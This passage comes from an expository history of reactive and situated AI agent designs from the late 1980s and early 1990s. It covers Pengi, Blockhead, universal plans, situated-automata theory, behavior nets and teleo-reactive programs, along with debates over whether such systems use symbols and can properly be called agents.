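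Brooks could accept part of Etzioni's argument. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he describes an airline reservation system as situated in the world, because it responds to events as they happen, even though it has no body. He disagreed with Etzioni about which problems are peripheral. A softbot receives its world in symbols, since a directory listing already consists of separate, named files, while the robot Allen received twelve distances. Experiments with softbots therefore can't show whether an agent could get from raw sensor readings to a useful description of a room, which is where Brooks thought earlier robots had failed.

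The softbot Etzioni was building had no body, but it did plan, and it led his group to study planning with incomplete information and how to interleave planning with execution. It therefore doesn't fit Müller's account, which cites Etzioni's softbots as systems that, like Brooks's robots, have neither models nor central control. Allen had a body but did not plan, and Shakey had a body and planned, so whether an agent needs a body is a separate question from whether it needs a model. At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman had already written a program that operated in a video game with neither a physical body nor stored plans.

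## Situated action: acting without executing a plan, 1987–1993

Agre and Chapman's case against stored plans drew on studies of how people behave. The most influential was *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. She filmed first-time users of a large photocopier that had an on-screen help system. They worked in pairs so that they would tell each other what they thought was happening. Suchman transcribed each session in columns, separating the actions the machine could detect from everything else the users said and did.

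The machine could detect little besides button presses and the movement of its own parts. Its help system displayed a few questions about the job, selected a procedure matching the answers, and treated each action it detected as the next step. When the same instruction appeared twice, users could not tell whether to do the next page or whether their first attempt had failed. At other times they pressed the expected button for a mistaken reason, and the machine carried on, where a human helper would have heard their confusion.

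Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource for action and does not control it. People use plans to prepare for an action and to explain it afterwards, but while acting they respond to the circumstances they find. Her example was a canoeist who plans a route down some rapids. Once in the water, she wrote, the canoeist abandons the plan and relies on whatever skills are available.

Suchman's films support the point that plans leave a lot to work out on the spot. Her canoe example goes further, and the psychologist Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, co-author of the physical symbol system hypothesis, answered it sharply in *Situated Action* (1993). They point out that a good plan for running rapids includes ways of getting back on course, and that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. They add that Suchman allows, on the same page, that the plan may determine how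 the run begins.

Agre and Chapman (1988) made the weaker point in *What are plans for?* with a walk in Boston. They gave three people who didn't know the area a single sentence of directions from Agre's flat to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were to cross Essex Street, which had no sign at that corner, and then go left "up the hill". They omitted a fence the walkers had to go around and a parking lot they could cut across. All three found the way easily. A program that executed the sentence literally would have got stuck at the first corner, but people could fill the gaps from what they saw and what they knew about cities. The walkers still needed the directions to know where to go.

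If acting depends mostly on something other than a plan, it should be possible to build a system that acts sensibly without one. Agre and Chapman wrote the program Pengi to show this.

### Pengi and the bee it is chasing

The program Pengi plays Pengo, an arcade game in which the player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks. Bees hunt the penguin, which can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. A kicked block slides in a straight line until something stops it. The game is fast, and the bees and blocks keep moving. Agre and Chapman (1987) claim that the program engages in complex, apparently planned activity without explicit models of the world.

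A visual system inspects the game, a central system decides what to do, and a simple motor system moves the penguin. The central system is combinational logic, a circuit of gates whose output depends only on its present input. It has no memory, no list of the objects in the game and no plan.

The visual system does have memory, in the form of visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image. The central circuit can make the visual system place or move a marker, and the visual system returns what is at the marked places. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman 1989) describes a smaller program with a subset of the same visual system, in which anything without a marker is effectively invisible to the circuit.

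The markers support what Agre called deictic representation. Linguists call words such as "this" and "here" deictic because what they refer to depends on who is speaking and where. A conventional AI program might have the symbols BEE-34 and BEE-35, each of which always names the same bee. Pengi instead has the-bee-I-am-chasing, which picks out different bees at different times. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) explains that such a representation identifies a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing.

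One rule about the-bee-I-am-chasing therefore works for every bee, and the program never has to work out which bee on the screen is BEE-34. But Pengi cannot represent a particular bee as a lasting individual. In a 1986 paper that Chapman later republished on his website Meaningness, he and Agre wrote that, for this kind of representation, things that look the same *are* the same. A marker can follow a bee while Pengi is dealing with it, but once the marker has moved on, Pengi cannot recognise that bee as the one that nearly caught it a minute ago.

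In an example Agre and Chapman work through in detail, the penguin wants to kill a bee, but no block is in line with it. One block, which they label the-projectile-cube, would slide right if kicked until it hit another, the-stop-cube, and would stop directly above the bee. A planner would produce four steps: go to the left side of the-projectile-cube, kick it, go to its top side, and kick it again. While carrying them out, it would have to keep checking that the bee had not wandered off and that no other bee had moved the blocks.

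Pengi's visual system searches for a block in line with the bee, finds none, and then detects the pair of blocks. These results go into the central circuit, whose output sends the penguin towards the first block. A moment later the circuit computes its output again from scratch, with no record of the earlier choice. As long as the arrangement holds, the output stays the same, and the penguin arrives and kicks. The block is now above the bee, and this new visual pattern sends the penguin to the top of the block. There it is next to a block with a clear path to the bee, so it kicks again.

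The planner and Pengi may make the same moves, but the planner's executive makes the last kick because it has reached step four of its plan, while Pengi makes it because it detects that the kick will probably kill the bee. If the bee moves into line with another nearby block after the first kick, Pengi can use that block, whereas the executive continues with step three.

Pengi does not simulate the sliding block, although the four-step sequence shows foresight and Agre and Chapman say that Pengi "visualizes" what will happen. The designers knew how blocks slide and wired the circuit to respond to patterns that make a hit likely. Pengi has no world model that would let it work out the result of an unfamiliar kind of kick. Its goals are mostly implicit too. The aim of killing bees exists only in the wiring, although a marker stores which bee Pengi is after.

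Agre and Chapman describe Pengi's play as pretty decent and say that it combined its routines in useful ways they had not expected. It also regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for. Vera and Simon were less impressed by the task. A Pengo player controls only one penguin and can see every object in the game, so Pengi never has to coordinate several agents or allow for things out of sight. This limits what can be learned from Pengi about everyday life, where much of what matters is out of view.

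### Too many situations to store

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed that a robot could avoid planning while it acts by following a universal plan, a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot might meet. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders about knocking them over. The robot never needs a new plan, because the rule already covers any arrangement of blocks the baby leaves. If the robot identifies its situation from its current sensor readings alone, a universal plan is a policy for a purely reactive system.

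Two years later, Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that such rules would be far too big to build. Matthew Ginsberg, a researcher at Stanford, supposed that a robot has n binary sensors and a actuators, each of which it can switch on or off. The sensors have 2ⁿ combinations of readings, and he assumed that every combination can occur. A universal plan assigns one of 2ᵃ combinations of actions to each, so the number of different universal plans is

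(2^a)^(2^n)

With only five sensors and one actuator, this already comes to 2³², or more than four billion.

Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could implement these plans. A gate with two inputs can be any of 16 types. The designer has to connect each gate input and each actuator to one of the g gates or n sensors. So g gates can form at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

different circuits. If there are fewer circuits of a given size than universal plans, most plans need a bigger circuit. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates is on the order of 2ⁿ. Solving his formula for a single actuator gives smaller numbers, but they still grow exponentially:

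| Binary sensors | Possible situations | Gates that most universal plans need, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 20 million |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | about 15 billion |

Allowing the robot to be slightly wrong does not help much. Even if it only decides whether to act, the number of gates grows exponentially, as the table shows.

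The argument concerns rules picked at random from all possible rules, and Ginsberg knew that the rules a robot needs might be simpler. He thought it was up to Schoppers to argue that they were, but he doubted they were. If the baby kept moving the first block, Ginsberg said, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on where the baby was and even on whose baby it was, since he could discipline his own more effectively.

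He was less critical of Pengi. He called it an approximate universal plan that sometimes gives the wrong action, which he considered entirely reasonable for a video game. He also accepted that a designer might prepare a robot for every reasonably likely event. But he thought a fixed circuit would be too inflexible for tasks in which an agent can do better by thinking harder, and he suggested that this ability distinguishes cognitive behaviour from other behaviour. By that test, Pengi's behaviour is not cognitive, because giving its circuit more time would not improve its choice of actions.

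As a test case, Ginsberg proposed stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. Nilsson had found a universal plan for this task, but only by giving the robot special sensors, one of which detected how much of "fruitcake" was already in place. Ginsberg thought it hardly surprising that the task was easy with sensors that performed so much of it.

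### Chapman's reply and Blockhead

Chapman, who had proved how hard general planning can be, was sympathetic to arguments of this kind, but he denied that this one applied to Pengi. He gave two reasons, which he called structure and state.

Chapman argued that the counting argument would also make vision impossible, since a photograph with a million pixels has vastly more possible versions than anyone could list. Computers can process images and business records because these tasks are highly structured, and he saw every reason to expect the same of the link between perception and action. Ginsberg had noticed part of this difficulty. A planner also runs on a collection of gates, so he had to explain why his argument didn't rule out planning. He appealed to the intuition that people solve such problems by figuring out what to do, which works only because the world is fairly predictable. Chapman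 could appeal to the same predictability. Schoppers's defence also rested largely on the structure of planning problems, according to *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000).

People create some of this structure themselves. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) give the example of a hospital, where nobody can see whether an instrument is sterile. The staff therefore treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. This custom makes a fact about the past visible, so a nurse does not have to remember each depressor's history. A purely reactive machine could also sort the depressors correctly, although it would fail in a hospital that kept clean and dirty ones in the same drawer.

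The second reason was that Pengi has memory. A universal plan, as Ginsberg defined it, is a function from current sensor readings to actions, but Pengi's markers allow it to act differently when the readings are the same. Chapman cited a result by the vision researcher John Tsotsos, who had shown that recognising things in an image takes an exponential amount of circuitry if the system has no state and its possible inputs are unrestricted. With a small amount of state, the circuitry needed is only proportional to the number of pixels.

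To show both points at work, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day. He made the task more general than Ginsberg's, so that it copies whatever stack of lettered blocks is furthest to the right. It builds the copy from the bottom up, using five markers:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table, and then jumps it to the right until there are no more blocks. The marker is now at the bottom of the stack to copy.
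2. It reads the letter there, finds another block with that letter, and puts a second marker on it.
3. It moves a third marker up from that block to the top of the pile above it. If the second and third markers are not in the same place, something is in the way, so it moves the top block to a spot on the table that a fourth marker keeps track of. It repeats this until the block it wants is clear.
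4. It puts the block on the new stack, whose top the fifth marker tracks, and moves the first marker up one block in the original stack. If that marker is now in empty space, the copy is complete. If not, it goes back to step 2.

Chapman ran Blockhead on 45 blocks, which by his count have 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, configurations. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, and its central circuit has only 152 gates. Specifying one configuration takes 187 bits, and a circuit of two-input gates needs at least 186 gates for its output to depend on 187 inputs. So Blockhead's circuit cannot take in the whole arrangement at once. It processes a few marked places at a time and does not need to identify the blocks in the pile it is clearing away.

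Chapman blamed representation for making the problem look hard. A conventional program would start with a database of facts about every block and have to decide what to do in each of the many states the database can describe. Blockhead ignores most of the differences between those states.

The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, though, which does much of the processing. To find a block marked "k" in a scene of 45 blocks, it has to search the whole scene. Blockhead's visual system did this by reading the program's own data about the blocks, as Chapman acknowledged, so it never had to interpret an image. Ginsberg could have complained, as he did about Nilsson, that the sensors did the hard part. The complaint would be weaker here, because finding, jumping and tracking are useful for many tasks besides spelling. Chapman argued that human vision has the same basic operations, except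 for reading letters, and he said colours could replace the letters.

Ginsberg showed that no general method can store a good response to every situation in an arbitrary domain, so anyone who proposes a stored rule must explain why its task is an exception. Chapman showed that Ginsberg's own example, stacking blocks, is an exception, at least for a system with the right visual operations and a little memory. Neither result shows how many everyday tasks are like stacking blocks. Chapman accepted that many tasks require plans, but he thought attaching a conventional planner to a reactive system was the wrong way to provide them.

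### What was left of the reactive class

In the same reply, Chapman called it a common misapprehension "that Pengi is reactive. It isn't." This contradicts the many accounts that use Pengi as a standard example of a reactive agent. He was right in the strict sense of the term, because Pengi keeps state in its markers and so its action does not depend on its current input alone. He and Agre also disliked the word because it suggested a system that does nothing until something goes wrong, whereas Pengi looks for opportunities.

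Pengi's central circuit is purely reactive if one counts the visual system's reports as its input, so where Pengi's memory is located depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If Pengi had one movable camera instead of markers, the camera's direction would carry information from one moment to the next, just as a marker does. But one could describe that direction as a fact about the robot's body, or even about its surroundings, and the behaviour would be the same either way.

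The period's clearest example of a purely reactive system was the universal plan, as Ginsberg defined it, though this was more a specification for a robot than a robot. Pengi, Blockhead and most of Brooks's subsumption robots had reactive architectures but also some internal state. These machines tested the claim that an agent can do without a central symbolic model and stored plans.

None of the participants in this exchange refused to call such machines agents. Even Ginsberg, who thought universal plans were a bad idea, described them as a way for an agent to achieve its goal by looking up its situation in a large table. He disputed whether anyone could build that table.

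### Whether Pengi used symbols

Vera and Simon did not dispute how Pengi worked either, but they argued that it was a symbol system and so posed no threat to the symbolic account. They defined a symbol as a pattern that designates an object, an action or another symbol. The system must be able to compare such patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match. They argued that the-bee-that-is-chasing-me is a symbol because it designates any bee that is doing the chasing. If it were not, they said, then "this" and "she" would not be symbols either. They also counted the markers as internal representations, since nobody had attached anything to the blocks on the screen.

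Vera and Simon thought that their opponents had confused symbols with conscious thoughts. An experienced driver follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel, and writers on situated action took this as evidence that the driver interacts directly with the road. Vera and Simon replied that the driver's brain must still turn a complicated image into something like "the road curves left" and connect it to "turn left". They considered both to be symbols and held that the driver is unaware of the processing that links the image to the movement.

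Vera and Simon's best example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes. The player must move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. A planner can solve it by keeping a list of goals in memory. Vera and Simon described a program that looks at the pegs instead. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the goal peg. If it cannot move that disk there, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that disk to the remaining peg, and so on until it reaches a disk it can move. After each move, it looks at the pegs again and starts over. With three disks, this produces the shortest solution, which takes seven moves.

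This program doesn't need to remember anything between moves. If someone rearranges the disks, it carries on from the new position. It is therefore closer to being purely reactive than Pengi is, yet it consists of ordinary symbolic rules. Symbolic programs can also use deictic names. Vera had worked with Bonnie John and Newell on a symbolic program that modelled an expert player of Super Mario Bros. 3, and it used representations such as closest-enemy, which could pick out different enemies at different times. Agre's own thesis describes a second program that decides afresh at every moment what to do, using rules in a fairly conventional language, so improvising doesn't require doing without symbols.

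Vera and Simon's examples are convincing on this point, but their definition of a symbol is very broad. They write that DNA is symbolic and that the firing of a neuron can be a symbol. They say that we need not think of a connection wired directly from a condition to an action as symbolised, but that its signals still denote things. By this standard, a thermostat has a symbol for "too cold". Their initial definition of a symbol *system* is stricter, since it also requires a memory that stores structures of symbols and processes that modify them. But they call Brooks's robots "orthodox symbol systems" because the robots convert sonar readings into numbers and then into motor commands, which is a much easier test to pass.

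Pengi has representations in two of the senses Kirsh distinguishes, since its signals covary with the game and its markers are states that the program computes and then uses. But it doesn't have symbols that it can combine. One of Agre's representations was called the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with. Anyone who understands this phrase in English can also understand one about the bee that the ice cube will collide with, because the phrase has parts that can be reused. Pengi's circuit receives only a signal to which its designers gave that long name, so it would need new wiring to represent the bee. The word "she" differs from such a signal because an English speaker can put it into any number of new sentences.

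The same issue of *Cognitive Science* carried several replies. In *Situativity and Symbols*, James Greeno and Joyce Moore treated a symbol as something that can be interpreted as standing for something else, and symbol use as one special kind of interaction with a situation. On that view, a signal can guide a driver round a bend without being a symbol. In *Situated action*, William Clancey (1993) accused Vera and Simon of making a category error by assuming that processes in the brain are the same kind of thing as the words and diagrams that people create and use. He allowed that the word "symbol" can usefully be applied to words, smoke signals and maps in the brain, but insisted that a science of symbols has to distinguish how each develops and works.

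Agre called his reply *The Symbolic Worldview*. He had complained in his thesis that anything in human life can look like planning if viewed the right way. Similarly, a broad enough definition of "symbol" can make anything look like a symbol. Newell and Simon had offered their hypothesis as one that a counterexample could refute. If any signal with an effect counts as a symbol, nobody could build a counterexample, and we would learn very little from the hypothesis about what intelligence requires.

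Suchman also responded to Vera and Simon. In her book, she had asked how people come to understand one another, and how a person and a machine might do so. Vera and Simon treat social life mainly as a source of a person's knowledge, and think one can model that person's thinking without asking where the knowledge came from. The trouble at the photocopier arose between the users and the machine because each lacked information that the other had, so describing everything in the users' heads as symbols would not be enough to explain it.

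Much of the disagreement about Pengi therefore disappears once both sides say which kind of symbol they mean. Four years earlier, in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, Clancey (1989) had already accepted much of Vera and Simon's case. He admitted that Agre's programs were arguably not fundamentally different from conventional ones, and that hyphenated names such as "potentially-attacking-bee" only made explicit that a program's internal names always depend on its own point of view. He thought the bigger problem was that Agre and Chapman had decided in advance that the game contained bees, blocks and chases, and the program could never divide it up differently. Clancey asked how names that meant something to them could ever mean something to the robot.

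## Beliefs and goals ascribed to simple circuits, 1985–1994

Clancey asked what a name such as the-bee-I-am-chasing could mean to the robot, which assumes that it must mean something to the robot. Stanley Rosenschein, who directed the AI centre at SRI in California, had already proposed that it need not. On his view, a machine's state has to mean something only to the designer, who must build the machine so that the state occurs only when the corresponding condition holds in the world. A machine could then know things without containing any symbols, and people who think that agents need knowledge and goals might still count a bare circuit as an agent.

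In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) contrasted his approach, which he called situated-automata theory, with the usual view that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from the sentences it stores. He developed the theory with Leslie Kaelbling, at SRI and then at his own company, Teleos Research.

### What a rain sensor knows

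The theory rests on one definition, which Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, state as follows. A component x of a machine carries the information that p in world state s if p is true in every possible world state in which x has the same value as in s. In symbols:

s ⊨ K(x, p) if and only if p holds in every possible state s′ where x(s′) = x(s)

Imagine a world in which only rain wets the ground, and the ground stays wet for a while after the rain stops. A machine has a rain sensor on its roof and a moisture sensor in the soil. Only three states are possible:

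| State | Weather | Ground | Rain sensor | Moisture sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | raining | wet | 1 | 1 |
| B | rain has just stopped | wet | 0 | 1 |
| C | dry | dry | 0 | 0 |

If the rain sensor reads 1, the world must be in state A, so the sensor carries the information that it is raining and that the ground is wet, although it never touches the ground. If the moisture sensor reads 1, the world could be in A or B, so the sensor carries the information that the ground is wet but not that it is raining. Together the sensors can carry information that neither carries alone. A rain reading of 0 with a moisture reading of 1 occurs only in B, so the pair carries the information that the rain has just stopped.

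The designer relies on the regularity "if it is raining, the ground is wet" by leaving out any state with rain and dry ground. Nothing in the machine stores that sentence.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties*, pointed out that knowledge defined in this way obeys S5, a standard logic of knowledge. In S5, a system knows only true things, knows everything that follows from what it knows, and knows what it does and does not know. People fall well short of this, but the rain sensor meets these conditions without any reasoning, because they follow from the way the definition groups states by the sensor's value. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, called knowledge of this kind external and found that its properties depend in subtle ways on what one assumes about the system.

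The information a sensor carries depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose the rain sensor can stick at 1 in dry weather. This adds a state D, with no rain, dry ground, a rain reading of 1 and a moisture reading of 0. A rain reading of 1 is now compatible with both A and D, so the sensor no longer carries the information that it is raining. This is true even when the sensor is working correctly in a storm, because the definition covers every possible state with the same reading. The two sensors together still carry the information during a storm, since both read 1 only in A. But if the rain sensor can also stick while the ground is wet from earlier rain, the pair no longer carries it either.

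Under Rosenschein's definition, a machine cannot have false beliefs, because it has the information that it is raining only if its state guarantees that it is. People can have false beliefs, for example when they mistake a sprinkler for rain, and an account of agency based on belief normally allows for this. The definition therefore gives circuits a kind of knowledge but not beliefs of that sort. It is also very strict. Any real sensor can fail, so if the designer counts every possible failure, a real robot knows almost nothing about its surroundings.

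*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes a probabilistic version that Rosenschein worked out with a visiting student, Michal Irani. In this version, information from different components no longer simply accumulates. A rain reading of 1 may make rain very likely, but adding a moisture reading of 0 may make it very unlikely. The solution was to have the designer state bounds on a condition's probability given only part of the machine's state.

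In Kirsh's terms, Rosenschein's theory uses the weakest sense of representation, covariation, and requires it to hold without exception. Clancey's objection still applies, because the readings mean rain only to the designer.

### Reasoning before the machine runs

Rosenschein also wanted to build machines this way, including machines with memory. His method is to work out what the machine's old state and current input imply must be true one clock tick later, then choose the new state that captures as much of this as possible. If the machine lost its moisture sensor, it could set a memory bit whenever the rain sensor read 1. One tick later, that bit would carry the information that the ground is wet, even if the rain had stopped. Rosenschein proved by induction that if the first state is correct and the inputs are never wrong, every later state is correct.

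His program RULER automated this work. The designer describes the environment with logical rules, written in a language like Prolog, and lists the conditions to track. RULER searches backwards from each condition to the inputs that could establish it and produces a circuit.

Rosenschein illustrates the idea with a machine that tracks the age of someone called Fred. One component stores a minimum age and a bit that shows whether it has any information. The designer adds the rule that people aged 18 or over can vote. If one source shows that Fred is at least 14 and another that he is at least 19, the circuit keeps the larger number, compares it with 18, and signals that he can vote. The running machine only compares two numbers, and contains no rule about voting and no symbol for Fred.

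The logical search may take a long time, but the finished circuit updates in a fixed time. The designer can stop the search early and still get a correct circuit, though one that carries less information. Rosenschein acknowledged that the circuit may need exponentially many gates in the worst case, the same limit Ginsberg identified for universal plans. He tested RULER only on a few small examples, such as tracking objects.

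RULER produces the part of a machine that perceives. Kaelbling (1988) introduced GAPPS, a compiler that produces the part that acts, in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*. In her design, the perceiving part holds all the memory, so the acting part is purely reactive with respect to the signals it receives, much like Pengi's central circuit. The designer gives GAPPS a goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. GAPPS turns these into a list of conditions paired with actions, and the circuit performs the action for the first condition that is true.

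One of Kaelbling's examples is a robot that has to fetch a hammer and a saw. Combining a program for fetching the hammer with one for fetching the saw does not work if the tools are in different rooms, because no movement fits both. So the designer adds a rule that the robot should go for the nearer tool if it has neither, and once it has one, hold on to it and fetch the other. If it drops the hammer on the way to the saw, the circuit sends it to whichever tool is now nearer.

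Another robot has to avoid crashing, move a block to a certain room and not bother people, in that order of priority. It pushes the block until it gets stuck in a corner, where the robot cannot get behind it without hitting a wall. The robot then asks someone to move the block, and goes back to pushing once the block is free. Kaelbling and Rosenschein stress that the compiler does all the symbolic work on goals in advance and the running robot only tests conditions, even though it appears to weigh good manners against getting the job done.

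Kaelbling proved that the compiler is correct, but only in a weak sense. Each action must be consistent with the robot eventually achieving its goal, but need not bring the goal closer. Standing still for a moment is consistent with fetching a hammer later, so a robot that never moved could meet this condition at every moment. She wanted to require progress toward the goal, but found no definition of progress that worked for every task.

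If the goal is fixed and exists only in the designer's specification, it is debatable whether the robot has it. Kaelbling and Rosenschein themselves call it somewhat superfluous to attribute such a goal to the machine. For goals that change while the machine is running, they offer a definition in terms of information. A component x has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies N, where N is a fixed top-level goal that they call Nirvana:

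G(x, p) ≡ K(x, p → N)

They note that an impossible condition always counts as a goal on this definition, and set such cases aside as trivial. But the same problem arises for conditions that are possible but false, because in ordinary logic "p implies N" is true whenever p is false. A component that carries the information that p is false therefore has p as a goal. When the sensors work properly, a moisture reading of 0 carries the information that the ground is dry, so the moisture sensor has the goal that the ground is wet. The definition could avoid this by requiring p to imply N in every possible state, but then the machine's goals would never change.

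### Goals that stay in the machine

Pattie Maes at MIT wanted machines of this kind to have goals while they were running. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) describes an agent as a collection of competence modules, each able to do one thing, with no central controller to choose between them. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* (Rhodes, 1995), by her colleague Bradley Rhodes, gives the example of a module that puts a ball in a box. Its preconditions are that the box is open and the ball is in the robot's gripper. Like a STRIPS operator, it also has an add list of what running it should make true ("ball in box") and a delete list of what running it should make false ("ball in gripper").

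Each module also has an activation level, a number that rises and falls. A goal adds activation to the modules that would achieve it, and a true sensor reading adds activation to the modules that have it as a precondition. Through links between modules, one that cannot run yet activates others that could make its missing preconditions true, and one that can run activates others whose preconditions it would make true. Modules also inhibit others that would undo their preconditions. A module runs when its preconditions are true and its activation passes a threshold.

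Suppose a robot's goal is to have a ball in a box. The box is open and the ball is on the floor. The goal activates the module that puts the ball in the box, but the gripper is empty, so this module cannot run. It passes activation to the module that picks up the ball, which runs once its activation is high enough. The robot can then put the ball in the box. The network never stores this sequence as a plan, but it keeps its activation levels from one moment to the next, so it is not purely reactive.

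The network has no variables, so a robot that uses fifty tools needs fifty modules just to fetch them. When Rhodes worked around this and tried tasks with five or ten steps, the robot sometimes repeated a failed action forever. When he adjusted the settings to prevent this, it often switched back and forth between two solutions. In *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents* (1998), Jörg Müller (not the critic of Brooks) welcomes the addition of goals but finds the network's behaviour hard to predict and verify.

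In 1994, Nilsson published a different design, which he called teleo-reactive programs. Such a program is an ordered list of rules. The robot continually looks for the first rule whose condition is true and performs its action for as long as that rule remains the first true one. The top rule's condition is the goal, and each action should normally make the condition of a higher rule true. A list for the ball and the open box might be:

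1. If the ball is in the box, do nothing.
2. If the robot is holding the ball and is at the box, let go.
3. If the robot is holding the ball, move towards the box.
4. If the robot is at the ball, grasp it.
5. Otherwise, move towards the ball.

The robot starts with rule 5, reaches the ball, grasps it under rule 4 and sets off for the box under rule 3. Halfway there, someone knocks the ball out of its gripper and it rolls away. Rule 3 no longer applies, so the robot goes after the ball under rule 5, picks it up and sets off again. If that person puts the ball in the box while the robot is chasing it, rule 1 applies and the robot stops. The robot doesn't need to remember what it was doing. If its sensors can determine whether each rule's condition holds, it is purely reactive.

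This robot's goal is written in its program, and the robot continuously checks whether it has been met, but the goal does little to guide the robot's actions. If a programmer changed rule 1 to "if the ball is on the shelf", the robot would still carry the ball to the box and then grasp and release it indefinitely, because rules 2 to 5 lead to the box regardless. In Maes's network, by contrast, a new goal of having the ball on the shelf would send activation to a module that shelves balls, if there was one. Nilsson's programs can also take parameters, so a programmer can write one list of rules for any destination and supply the destination when the robot runs.

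*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) defined autonomous agents as systems that try to satisfy time-dependent goals in an unpredictable environment. Maes's own network fits this definition well. The five-rule list fits only if it is enough for the robot to check a goal without using it to choose its actions.

### Thermostats and light switches

If a moisture sensor can have knowledge and goals, perhaps they are too easy to have. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had discussed this in 1978 in a passage that Wooldridge and Jennings quote. He thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, we might say that a thermostat that turns on the heating believes the room is too cold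 and wants it to be warmer. He thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we only partly know.

In his 1989 doctoral thesis, Nigel Seel showed that even very simple automata can consistently be given intentional descriptions, meaning descriptions in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. In 1990, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham showed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current exactly when it believes we want it to, and regard flicking the switch as our way of telling it what we want. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that more or less anything can be given an intentional description.

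The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. He calls anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way an intentional system. A light switch qualifies, so defining agents by what one can ascribe to them does not separate them from switches. Shoham argued that describing the switch this way gains us nothing, because we understand its mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

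Wooldridge and Jennings propose defining an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. They add that the description should include at least one attitude like belief or knowledge, and at least one like desire or intention.

The robot that backs away from people fails this test. The rule that each wheel turns faster as something gets closer on its side describes the robot completely. Saying that it wants to keep away from things is no simpler and gives worse predictions. If two people approach at the same speed, one on each side, both wheels turn equally fast and the robot drives straight ahead, even into a wall that its side sensors cannot detect.

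Herbert, Brooks's can-collecting robot, is much easier to describe by its goals than by its mechanics. A full mechanical description would cover 24 processors, dozens of sensors and the wiring between them, but someone who knows only that Herbert wants drink cans can predict that it will turn towards a can and reach for it. If its wheels jam and its arm reaches for nothing, the observer can say that Herbert mistakenly believes it has lined itself up with a can. Almost any failure can be explained by adding a false belief, but each addition makes the description longer, and a robot that failed often enough would eventually be easier to describe mechanically.

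A purely reactive system can also pass this test, which depends on how compactly goals and beliefs summarise a system's behaviour, whether or not the system has any memory. For example, a machine could stack Ginsberg's nine blocks by looking up each arrangement in a table. Even with only 9! arrangements, the table would fill more than 7,000 pages at fifty rows a page, while "it wants to spell 'fruitcake'" predicts most of the machine's moves.

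Whether a system counts as an agent may also depend on who describes it. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it in terms of beliefs and desires. A visitor to the laboratory may need to treat Herbert as wanting cans, while the engineer who wired it may find it simpler to think about the circuits. Herbert would then be an agent for the visitor but not for the engineer, and could stop being one for the visitor if the engineer explained the wiring well enough.

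Wooldridge and Jennings point out that complete knowledge of a system is not always practical to use. Nobody explains why a menu appears on a computer screen by tracing the workings of the whole machine, even if they have its full technical description. So one could define the observer as someone with all the information about a system but only ordinary human powers of calculation. Herbert might then count as an agent even for its engineer, though perhaps not for someone who could mentally simulate its 24 processors.

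If observers are left out, the result of comparing the lengths of the two descriptions depends on how accurate they have to be. Knowing that Herbert wants cans does not tell anyone which way it will go around a desk, so if the description has to predict every movement, the comparison favors the mechanical one. If rough predictions are enough, it favors the intentional one for almost any complicated machine that tends to bring about a particular result. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition does not specify how accurate the description must be.

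## What systems without memory or concepts cannot do

Someone who says that Herbert wants drink cans may expect too much of it. A person who wants a can might remember seeing one in the next room, take a colleague's advice about where to look, or settle for a mug. Herbert could do none of these things. Kirsh based his reply to Brooks on such abilities. He wrote it in 1987, when Brooks's robots were still new, and it appeared in 1991. He reads Brooks as claiming that 97% of human activity needs no concepts and runs on control mechanisms that people share with insects.

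Brooks preferred to say that this activity needs no representations. Kirsh speaks of concepts instead, partly because wires that covary with the world already count as representations in the weakest sense. He also wanted to ask about more than planning with a world model. People can recall a similar case, draw an analogy or leave themselves a reminder without consulting a model of the world, but he thinks they need concepts to do so. So even if people rarely plan, they may still think often. He also argues that thinking can be fast, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds.

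The change of word also means that Kirsh could be right that people use concepts all the time even if Brooks is right that a robot needs no central model to cross a room.

### Exchanging representation for control

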